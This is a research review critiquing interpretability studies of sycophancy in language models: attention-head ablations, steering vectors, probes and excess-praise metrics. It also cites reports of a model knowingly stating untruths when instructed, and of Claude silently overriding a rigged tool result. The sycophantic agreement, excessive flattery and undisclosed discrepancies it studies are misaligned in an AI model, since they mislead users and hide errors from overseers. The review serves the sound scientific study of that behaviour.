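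These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a few very large values can produce a correlation near 1. In Gemma's factual task, connections from shared heads had on average 355 times the effect of other connections, so the correlation may mostly reflect the same few connections being large in each task. The shared heads were much less dominant in Gemma-2-9B, where their advantage in the sycophancy task was only fourfold.

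### Silencing the shared heads

The central experiment set the output of the shared heads to zero. Gemma-2-2B then agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on the true/false questions went from 69% to 70%.

Silencing these heads increased agreement, so in the intact model they were helping it to disagree. If they had pushed the model towards the user, as opinion heads do, silencing them would have reduced agreement. We would expect this result if the heads carried a signal that the claim is wrong, which only sometimes outweighs the pull to agree.

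Pandey takes the unchanged accuracy to show that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the heads qualified because their output differs between true and false statements, and the model separates the two just as well without them. The judgement must be available elsewhere in the network, and the shared heads probably pass it on rather than compute it. This fits the attention patterns in Gemma, where the top shared heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong, so the information about correctness must already be present at those positions.

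The accuracy figure shows that the silenced model doesn't just say yes to everything in the true/false format, where doing so should give about 50%. It does not rule this out for the question "Am I correct?". To find out, one would need to count how often the silenced model agrees with users who are right.

The result also varies across models. The table shows how much each model's preference for agreeing over disagreeing changed, measured as a difference in logits, when Pandey silenced either the shared heads or a random set of heads with matching output weights. Positive numbers mean more agreement.

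| Model | Shared heads silenced | Change | Change with matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Three other models clearly resemble Gemma-2-2B. In Mistral, silencing the shared heads has little more effect than silencing random ones. In Qwen3-8B it has the opposite effect, cutting agreement with wrong opinions from 100% to 39%, so the heads support agreement in that model.

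Pandey also cites Qwen3-8B as a model whose factual accuracy survives the silencing, but its score of 50% both before and after is not evidence of this. The factual task has two possible answers and uses matched true and false statements, so 50% is apparently chance, and the model had no accuracy above chance to lose. Qwen2.5-32B is better evidence, because its accuracy started at 68.5% and fell only to 67.5%.

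Another test gives a result that is hard to reconcile with resistance. Pandey disabled every attention head and then restored the shared ones, most important first. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to return sycophancy to at least its usual level. Phi-4 normally agrees with 1% of wrong opinions, but with a single head restored it agreed with 41%. Pandey infers that the heads which detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. Results from the intact network deserve more weight, because a network with nearly all its attention disabled is far from any state it reaches in ordinary use, and its agreement may mean very little.

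### What the comparison builds in

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, which also reports the September experiments on opinion heads, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) object to how Pandey found the shared heads. Both sets of prompts in the sycophancy task contain an opinion in the same words, and only its truth differs. Subtracting one average from the other therefore cancels the model's response to opinions in general and leaves its response to falsehood. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. If so, some overlap with a true/false task is expected, because both rankings measure the same thing.

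The objection is right about what Pandey's heads are, and it explains why they oppose agreement in Gemma while the opinion heads promote it. The studies made different comparisons from Pandey's and from each other's. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, while Genadi and colleagues compared conversations in which the model gave in with ones in which it held firm. One should not expect these comparisons to find the same heads, and "sycophancy circuit" is a misleading name for what Pandey found.

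But the objection barely weakens the claim that the network registers the error. If the model agreed blindly in the strict sense, a user's false claim would leave no trace of its falsity, and there would have been nothing for the sycophancy ranking to pick up. The heads that respond to false statements also respond to false beliefs, and this is a real result even if the design made it likely.

A more serious problem is that the shared direction may encode only the model's coming reply. Pandey reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to say yes or no. Gemma-2-2B disagrees with 72% of wrong opinions and presumably agrees with most right ones, so comparing the two largely means comparing upcoming noes with upcoming yeses. The true/false questions have the same problem. When Pandey translated Gemma's shared direction into vocabulary, one end favoured words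 like "neither" and "nothing" and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed". A direction that encoded only the reply would also produce this pattern.

Qwen3-8B agrees with every wrong opinion, so its reply hardly varies. Yet 25 of its top 34 heads are shared between the tasks, which means their output must reflect something besides the choice between yes and no, though it could still reflect how strongly the model favours yes. This is probably the study's best evidence that a network can encode the falsity of a claim while endorsing it. The endorsement may not be sycophantic, however, because the model is at chance on plain true/false questions and also accepts falsehoods that no user has endorsed.

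### Agreement on questions without a right answer

If the shared heads respond to falsehood, they should respond less to matters of opinion, which can't be false. Pandey tested contested claims, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and ranked the heads by how much they differed between agreeing and disagreeing. In five models, far more heads than chance would predict ranked near the top for sycophancy, factual falsehood and opinion alike. The number ranged from 4 in Gemma-2-2B to 29 in Llama-3.3-70B.

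However, the heads write opinion agreement along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Pandey concludes that the model reuses the same heads but that what they write is specific to the task, so the model does not represent agreeing with an opinion as a kind of falsehood.

The heads' role in opinion agreement is doubtful. Silencing them reduced Llama-3.3-70B's agreement by 6.5 percentage points, slightly increased Gemma-2-2B's, and had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen3-8B. The heads may contribute whenever a model evaluates something, as a comparison in Llama-3.1-8B suggests. Of the 100 sparse autoencoder features that responded most to the sycophancy contrast, 41 were also among the top 100 for false statements, and 24 were among the top 100 for positive and negative film reviews. The overlap with falsehood is larger,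 but a good part of it seems to reflect evaluation in general.

### When the model has already agreed

The override account concerns cases where a model agrees with a falsehood, but the ablation in Gemma provides little evidence about those cases. Silencing the heads raised agreement by 53 percentage points, and that increase comes from prompts on which the intact model had disagreed. This shows that the model relies on the signal when it disagrees. The intact model already agreed in 28% of cases, and the experiment does not show whether the signal was overridden in those cases or was absent.

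Ignorance could explain some of those cases. Vennemeyer and colleagues first checked that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Pandey skips this check and counts any agreement with a wrong opinion as sycophantic, but a model with two billion parameters will get some trivia questions wrong even without pressure. The decisive test would measure the falsity signal only on questions that the model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong under pressure.

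Pandey comes closest to this with the logit lens. At each layer, the lens gives the log-odds of the model's reply against its opposite, and Pandey subtracted the average over trials where the model gave in from the average over trials where it resisted:

DIFF = mean(resisted) − mean(gave in)

In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaks at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and falls to 8.9 by the last layer. In Mistral-7B, it peaks at 6.6 two layers before the last and ends at 3.5. Pandey interprets this pattern to mean that the network first arrives at the correct reply and then overrides it.

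*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is a precedent for this idea. It gave models worked examples with wrong labels and found that predictions read from the middle layers were more accurate than the final output. Removing five late attention heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, across 14 datasets.

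Pandey's measure cannot show the same for sycophancy, because it gives only the difference between two groups of trials and not the average for either. A peak of 20 could come from averages of 25 on the trials where the model resisted and 5 on those where it gave in, which would mean it favoured the right reply before giving in. The averages could also be 15 and −5, in which case it never favoured the right reply on the trials where it gave in. Reporting the two averages separately would show which is true.

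### A false claim and a contrary answer

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model might mark the claim as false without having retrieved Canberra, perhaps because "Sydney" and "capital" fit together badly in what it learned. It might also have retrieved Canberra. The model registers the error in both cases, but it has retrieved an answer that it then fails to give only in the second.

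Pandey prompts the model to judge whether the user is correct, and a model can answer no without knowing the right answer. The experiments therefore bear on whether the model represents the user's claim as false, but they provide little evidence about whether it also represents a contrary answer.

Chen and colleagues had the models choose among four options, which does require an answer, and their results suggest that the models hold no answer contrary to the user's. They trained probes on the output of the retrieval heads, which write the candidate answer into the last position. The probes could read the correct answer from these heads when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when the user gave one. The opinion heads held no strong trace of the correct answer either. Some heads do encode the model's original answer after bare pushback, but that is not evidence against this finding,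 because the model has already written that answer in the conversation and a head could copy it from there.

Probes on selected heads at one position may miss an answer stored elsewhere, for example at the options. The two sets of results are still compatible, because a model might carry forward a signal that the user's option is wrong while retrieving that option as its answer. This would count as override in Pandey's sense, but "knows the right answer and withholds it" would describe it poorly.

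If a model represents the user's claim as false but has not retrieved the correct answer, an intervention that strengthens this representation might stop the model from endorsing the error, but the model would still have to retrieve the correct answer before it could give it.

### What changes at 70 billion parameters

The evidence for a compact set of heads weakens in the largest models. To test whether the model needs the shared heads, Pandey replaced their outputs with their average outputs. The measure of necessity was 12.9% in Mistral-7B, against 0.5% for random heads, but it had the wrong sign in Llama-3.1-70B (−5.2%) and Llama-3.3-70B (−20.1%). Averaging the 57 shared heads of Llama-3.1-70B changed its rate of sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17.

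Pandey argues that removing about 1% of the heads changes little because a model with 5,120 heads has other routes for the same signal. This is plausible, and other work on language models has found such compensation. But it also protects the theory from a failed test that would have counted in its favour had it succeeded. Pandey adds that Llama-3.3-70B agrees with only 3.5% of wrong opinions, which leaves little room for the rate to move. But the theory predicts that the rate should rise, and it has plenty of room to rise from 3.5%.

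Zeroing the output of the same heads in Llama-3.3-70B did have a large effect, as the table shows. Averaging a head's output removes only the part that varies from prompt to prompt, including any signal about whether this particular claim is false. Zeroing also removes the constant part, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to truth. When zeroing changes the answer and averaging does not, the constant part is a likely cause. In the Gemma models, averaging also had a significant effect, so the evidence for a claim-specific signal is stronger there.

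Patching the shared heads' outputs from prompts with a right opinion into prompts with a wrong one restored only about 13% of the difference in the two Llama models, while patching random heads restored almost nothing or moved the answer the other way. Pandey calls this sufficiency, but most of the difference depends on other parts of the model.

The strongest evidence at this scale comes from removing a direction instead of heads. When Pandey projected the difference between wrong and right opinions out of the residual stream, agreement with wrong opinions rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B, by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. Large models therefore seem to use a signal that many components write along this direction. The signal may again partly reflect the model's upcoming "no", particularly in Llama-3.3-70B, which disagrees with almost every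 wrong opinion. If so, removing it would make the model agree more often even if the signal had nothing to do with truth.

The mid-layer peak also disappears in Llama-3.1-70B, where the logit-lens difference rises steadily to its maximum of 1.9 at the final layer. Pandey suggests that the override has spread over many layers. The steady rise is equally consistent with no override, and the logit lens cannot distinguish the two explanations.

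### Readings from inside Claude

All these experiments use models with public weights. For commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developers publish, much of which concerns behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knows is untrue when a system prompt tells it to, provided it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. This is a gap between belief and statement in a very capable model, but the pressure comes from an explicit instruction rather than a mistaken user, and the finding does not show what the network represents while it complies.

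In a related case, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They used the method from their paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in which they trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activation's content the description must contain.

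In one transcript, a user asks Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reports 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggest that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92.

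So a frontier model can hold two conflicting answers at the moment it replies, both visible inside it. No one has shown this much for sycophancy in the open models. The descriptions also mention deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where Claude gives its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as noticing the discrepancy, not as planning to deceive.

This last interpretation is the least secure. The descriptions often contain invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur over several tokens, which the references to deception do not. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but does not test the claimed awareness. The case is also a single transcript, and the model kept its own correct answer against a tool, which is close to the reverse of sycophancy. Equivalent evidence for sycophancy would be a graph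 in which the model gives a user's wrong answer of 492 while the feature for 91 is still active.

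## Agreement, truth and praise as separate directions

A model that detects a user's error and still agrees might be combining a general signal for agreement with a general signal for falsehood. It might also have a separate signal that appears only when it agrees with a false claim. If so, researchers could suppress that signal without changing other behaviour. Otherwise, any intervention has to act on agreement, truth or both, and may make the model contradict users who are right.

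Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise each have their own direction, and that one can steer each without disturbing the others. Their evidence for separating praise from agreement is fairly good, but a simpler explanation fits most of their results on the two kinds of agreement.

### Four kinds of reply

Their data sort replies by whether the model repeats the user's claim and whether its answer is right. For the sum 18 − 12, the cells are:

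| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the user's claim | Genuine agreement (user 6, model 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user 5, model 5) |
| Model contradicts the user | Correct disagreement (user 5, model 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user 6, model 5) |

They built nine datasets around this grid. One has 8,000 rows of one- and two-digit arithmetic. The other eight have about 4,000 rows each and cover which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, negated versions of both, "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, common factual claims, and counterfactual claims. They kept only questions that passed their knowledge filter, then independently varied whether the user is right and whether the reply opens with praise. To stop a probe from relying on the form of a compliment, they added remarks such as "That's a passable question" and "You are not exceptional".

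An unsteered Qwen3-30B almost never agrees with a false claim on questions this easy, so it probably did not write the thousands of sycophantic replies in the data. Vennemeyer and colleagues evidently supplied them. Therefore, only the steering experiments test whether the directions derived from these replies help to produce a sycophantic reply.

### Where the two kinds of agreement separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour, layer and dataset. They then combined each behaviour's nine directions into the main axis that the datasets share, and compared these axes across behaviours.

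In Qwen3-30B, the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, and the axes partly realign from layer 35. The two behaviours also become easier to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

In a classification test on Llama-3.3-70B's early layers, the method misclassified only 42 of 20,000 disagreements, but it labelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine agreements as sycophantic. In the late layers, those two error rates fell to 7.5% and 5.8%. The network therefore represents whether the reply agrees with the user well before this method can detect whether the agreement is justified.

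Praise becomes separable by layer 8, and its cosine similarity with both kinds of agreement stays below 0.2 throughout. The same overall pattern appears in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The low cosine for praise is not very surprising, because unrelated features should be nearly at right angles. In a space with d dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d, or about 0.02 for 2,000 dimensions. The cosine's fall from 0.99 to 0.07 needs more explanation, because the two kinds of agreement look the same on the surface.

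### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues next steered three models along these directions on new questions, towards more sycophantic agreement and praise and less genuine agreement. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, and the share of layers where steering was selective. Steering counted as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

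| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
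| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Praise required a separate test, in which the model completed the words "you are" and a trained classifier judged whether the completion was positive, neutral or negative. The results show that praise and agreement can change separately, although in Llama the praise vector also shifted another behaviour by almost 8 points.

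The selectivity between the two kinds of agreement is weaker evidence because of the models' baseline behavior. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If the vector for sycophantic agreement simply made the model more agreeable, sycophantic agreement would rise, but genuine agreement would stay the same because it was already at its maximum. Likewise, a vector that made the model less agreeable would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. Steering would therefore look selective in both tests even if both kinds of agreement shared a single direction.

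The researchers also tested which behaviours they could still detect after removing the directions for one of them. At each layer, they built a subspace from that behaviour's directions in the nine datasets and projected it out. Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced the AUROC for detecting it to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is about chance. In the later layers, sycophantic agreement was still detectable after they removed the subspace for genuine agreement or praise. In the first ten layers, removing either kind of agreement also made the other harder to detect, as one would expect from directions that nearly coincide. Steering one behaviour remained selective after they projected out the other two.

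### Harder questions and longer conversations

SycophancyEval is a benchmark derived from questions that invite common misconceptions. In one prompt, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Vennemeyer and colleagues ran 2,451 such prompts on Qwen3-30B without a knowledge filter. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%, so steering could raise or lower either rate.

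Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The vectors still act selectively, but the effects are small, even though the vectors were multiplied by 32, compared with 4 in the controlled tests. The model still agreed with misinformation 45.3% of the time. The reported selectivity scores, 4.5 and 2.9, equal the intended changes in percentage points because the measure counts any side effect below one point as one point.

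SYCON-Bench tests conversations in which a user builds on a false assumption or keeps pressing it for up to five turns. Directions learned from that benchmark's own replies also had modest effects. The sycophantic-agreement vector made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine-agreement vector only 0.02 turns earlier. The two vectors had much closer effects on the number of times the model reversed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither vector changed the rate of praise, but this adds little to the controlled result because neither benchmark was designed to elicit praise.

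### Two directions instead of three

The following derivation is original to this report, not a finding of Vennemeyer and colleagues. It covers what their method would measure in a network that has no feature for sycophancy.

Suppose the network has one direction a for agreement and one direction t for truth, at right angles to each other. Relative to the overall average, the mean activation for each kind of reply is:

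genuine agreement: a + t
sycophantic agreement: a − t
correct disagreement: −a + t
incorrect disagreement: −a − t

Suppose also that the four are equally common. The counts in the Llama test, with 10,000 of each kind of agreement and 20,000 disagreements, fit this if the disagreements divide evenly. The difference in means for sycophantic agreement is its own average minus the average of the other three:

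w_syc = (a − t) − ⅓[(a + t) + (−a + t) + (−a − t)] = (4/3)(a − t)

The same calculation for genuine agreement gives

w_gen = (4/3)(a + t)

The cosine between the two measured directions is then

cos = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

Only the relative strength of the two signals matters:

| Strength of truth relative to agreement, \|t\|/\|a\| | Cosine between measured directions |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.99 |
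| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.93 | 0.07 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues found these values in the early layers, at layer 20, and at layer 25. Two fixed directions can produce the whole curve if the truth signal starts very weak, grows until it is nearly as strong as the agreement signal, and then weakens somewhat. The result is the same whether t marks the truth of the user's claim or of the model's answer, because the two match whenever the model agrees, and swapping them only exchanges the two disagreement cells.

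Selective steering can follow as well. If the user wrongly says 5, the model can agree, which lies along a − t, or correct the user, which lies along −a + t. Adding a − t favours agreement twice over, because it pushes towards agreeing and towards the false answer. If the user rightly says 6, those two pushes conflict. The a part favours agreeing with the user, while the −t part favours a false answer, and here a false answer means disagreeing. The net push towards agreement is

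(a − t) · (a + t) = |a|² − |t|²

which is zero when the signals are equally strong. With |t|/|a| at 0.93, the push on false claims is about 14 times the push on true ones. Subtracting a + t works the same way, reducing agreement with true claims while its two parts nearly cancel on false ones. Steering should therefore become selective at the depth where the cosine falls, and Vennemeyer and colleagues do find that their steering effects first emerge around layer 20.

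Removing subspaces is a harder test for this account. When a − t and a + t are at right angles, projecting out one leaves the other intact, which fits the basic result. But if the ratio of truth to agreement differed between datasets, the nine directions for genuine agreement would together span both a and t, and removing them all would make sycophantic agreement undetectable too. Sycophantic agreement remained detectable, so either the ratio is stable across the datasets, the subspace had few dimensions, or the network has more than two relevant directions.

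A network with two completely separate features fits the measured geometry less well. If sycophantic and genuine agreement had equally strong features at right angles and shared nothing else, the same calculation would give a cosine of −0.6, but the measured value is 0.07. The two kinds of agreement must therefore share some component, even if the network also has a special feature for sycophancy.

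Evidence from attention heads weakly supports the same conclusion. Genadi and colleagues found only limited overlap between their direction for giving in to a challenge and "truthful" directions from earlier work, as expected of a direction like a − t, since truth is only part of it. They infer that factual accuracy and resistance to deference involve related but distinct mechanisms, which is compatible with two general signals. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues identified could supply the agreement signal, since they carry the user's view without strongly encoding the correct answer.

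### An experiment that would decide

The data show that the models represent praise separately from agreement, and that from the middle layers onward they encode both truth and agreement. The data don't show whether any feature is specific to sycophantic agreement.

The simplest test would be to add the sycophantic-agreement vector while the model answers questions that include no user opinion. If the vector is a − t, its truth component should push the model towards wrong answers. If it is instead a feature for deferring to false claims, accuracy should barely change.

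A stricter version would estimate t from plain true and false statements and a from agreement on matters of taste, then remove both from the sycophantic-agreement vector. If the remainder still changed agreement with false claims and nothing else, that would be good evidence for a dedicated feature. The test questions should be ones where the model sometimes agrees with the user's false claim and sometimes rejects it, so that the measured rates have room to rise or fall. The method also assumes that a truth direction fitted on plain statements still works when a user endorses the statement, which is a separate question.

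Existing data could help test the two-direction account. The classification test pools correct and incorrect disagreement, but if the account is right, the network should distinguish them about as well as it distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. If the signal were instead specific to sycophancy, there would be no reason to expect this.

### Why a single sycophancy vector still works

Earlier studies successfully steered "sycophancy" as one behaviour, but this does not show that there is only one mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain the success with a 2023 result by Nora Belrose, which shows that a difference in means overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of a concept, even if the labels mix several phenomena. If half of the examples labelled sycophantic contain flattery and half contain false agreement, the resulting vector combines the two, so adding it affects both.

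A coarse vector can also suppress agreement that a model should keep. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama-3-8B by having users state opposite positions in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and the reverse. A topic counted as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven of the 25 topics met this threshold, and nearly all of those were matters of taste. The model agreed with clear falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, less than 6% of the time, so the experiment mostly concerns agreement with opinions.

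Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones and added the difference at layer 8. Agreement had started above 93% both on sycophantic topics and with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. It fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on the true statements. A test with only sycophantic topics, or only false statements, would not have shown the drop on true statements.

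Two general signals, one for agreement and one for truth, would produce this uneven effect. Agreement that cats are better than dogs would depend on the agreement signal alone, while agreement that the Earth is round would also be supported by the truth signal and should survive more steering. The prompt in those tests told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, weaker steering with the same vector reduced agreement with true statements by 30%, compared with 3% under the friendly prompt. This difference would also make sense if the friendly prompt adds to the agreement signal, so that more of it remains after steering.

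Buchan finds the uneven effect puzzling because the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupy distinct subspaces, yet the steering vector projects about equally onto both. However, the subspaces may be distinct because one set of activations comes mostly from questions about things like pets and seasons and the other from scientific facts. The comparison used random splits, which mix the topics in both halves, so the halves would overlap more even if the model represented all agreement alike.

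### Agreement on facts and agreement on opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions. In the factual conversations, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees or gives a neutral view, and the user objects in a similar way. Another model wrote these turns. Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the last reply, and the researchers sorted the replies by whether the assistant gave in.

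They trained probes and built steering vectors on one type of conversation and tested them on the other.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
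| Range of factual sycophancy when steering with the factual vector | 68 points | 22 points |
| Range of factual sycophancy when steering with the opinion vector | 64 points | 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy when steering with the opinion vector | 80 points | 59 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy when steering with the factual vector | 82 points | 19 points |

In Gemma, either vector works about equally well on both types of conversation, but in Llama each works much better on its own type. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could reduce Llama's sycophancy only to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions without spoiling too many replies. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9% and 7%.

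The Gemma result is compatible with Pandey's finding that the direction for opinion agreement is nearly orthogonal to the direction for factual correctness. The directions for giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion can share an agreement component even if neither overlaps much with the truth direction.

Llama's result is harder to reconcile with the simplest two-direction account. If giving in on an opinion lies along a and giving in on a fact lies along a − t, their cosine should be positive, and close to zero only if the truth signal is much stronger than the agreement signal. Llama's cosine of −0.11 suggests that the agreement component itself differs between facts and opinions in this model. The factual vector doesn't support a firm conclusion, though, because it changed Llama's factual sycophancy by only 22 points, and Baez and colleagues suspect that spurious features of the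 data may have weakened it.

Wording may explain part of the contrast between the models. A simple classifier using only the replies' words reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual replies and 0.91 on its opinion replies, within 0.03 of the probes that read the activations. Gemma tends to give in with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and uses similar ones for opinions. A probe that had learned to detect these phrases would transfer well between the two, and Gemma would appear to have a unified representation of sycophancy. On Llama's replies, the word-based classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes found somewhat more information beyond the wording. Training the word-based classifier on one type of conversation and testing it on the other would show how much of Gemma's transfer comes from wording. The steering results are better evidence of a shared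 representation, although a vector that makes the model begin with an apology could also change the rest of the reply.

### Praise in ordinary use

In the steering experiments, praise was deliberately excessive. Measuring it in ordinary use requires a standard for how much praise a user deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, set that standard from the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the quality one would expect from that user, E, both between 0 and 1. The warranted praise is

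W = α σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and they fitted the constants to human judgements. Excess praise is whatever the model gives beyond that:

X = max(0, P − W)

P is the observed praise, summed over the sentences of the reply. X is calculated separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and the three values are then combined. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum exceeds expectations and warrants warm praise, but the same words count as excessive for an engineer, who only meets expectations by solving it. The formula does not include agreement, so a model can praise users excessively while contradicting them.

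The measure of excess praise matched human annotations with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 asked to judge the replies directly. It scored 0.843 when compared with the judgments of two schoolteachers untrained in the method. Excess praise appeared in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3-30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry.

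These rates strengthen the case for measuring praise separately, because excess praise is rarest on questions with a right answer, where factual sycophancy is easiest to test. They also limit what the steering result covers, because most of the praise these models give is for the outcome, such as calling an answer strong and nuanced, and relatively little is for the person. Calling an argument strong comes close to endorsing it, so the direction for "That is a strong argument" may not be independent of agreement, even if the direction for "You are brilliant" is, since a brilliant user can still be wrong. No steering experiment has yet compared the two directions.

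### Different mechanisms or different prompts

Probes can also separate sycophancy into finer kinds. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and, in each one, told it to play either a person with one of these tendencies or a balanced person. Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a text-only classifier identified the source of a reply just 57.8% of the time. They conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even though the outputs look much alike.

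That comparison gives the probes an advantage. The text classifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to choose among five conditions without training on labelled examples, so guessing would have scored 20%. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled activations and had at most four conditions to distinguish. More importantly, the activations came from the last token of the prompt, after the description of the person the model was to play, so a probe only had to detect which of a few fixed descriptions the prompt contained.

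Jain and colleagues therefore wrote another 80 situations without any description of a person. New probes still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But each mode had its own kind of situation: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or other social reward, or a hostile counterpart. A probe could score well by recognising hostility, regardless of how the model was about to respond. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the situations' text.

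The most informative test applied probes trained on the original prompts to the new situations. Without adjustment, accuracy at layer 18 was 35%, about the same as guessing. After correction for a constant difference between the two sets of activations, accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. Something about the modes therefore carries over between very different prompts, but it could be the emotional tone of a situation rather than a way of agreeing.

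The causal evidence for separate modes is weaker. Adding a mode's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking. The averages for warmth and conflict avoidance were 86% and 40%, with enormous variation between situations. Removing the directions had less than 7% of the effect of silencing the whole layer. All three modes also share a dominant direction and differ mainly in weaker ones, which is another reason a single sycophancy vector can work. The situations contain social pressure instead of checkable false claims, so the study provides little evidence about how a network represents agreement with a factual error.

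Perfect separation is easy in large activation spaces. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two-way labelling of d + 1 points in general position. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so such a boundary exists even for a random labelling of 80 situations. Testing on new examples, as Jain and colleagues did, guards against this kind of accident, but the boundary could still reflect a real difference between the prompts that is unrelated to the behaviour.

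The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* controls for such differences strictly. It presents each fact in ten formats, each with a true and a false version of the user's claim. Both versions have the same framing and the same assistant reply, such as "Yes, that's right", so a probe trained on these pairs cannot rely on tone, topic or an apology. But the versions differ only in whether the claim is true, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting truth alone. Separating deference from falsehood would also require cases where the model gives a wrong answer that contradicts the user.

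## Whether sycophantic falsehoods share a direction with other falsehoods

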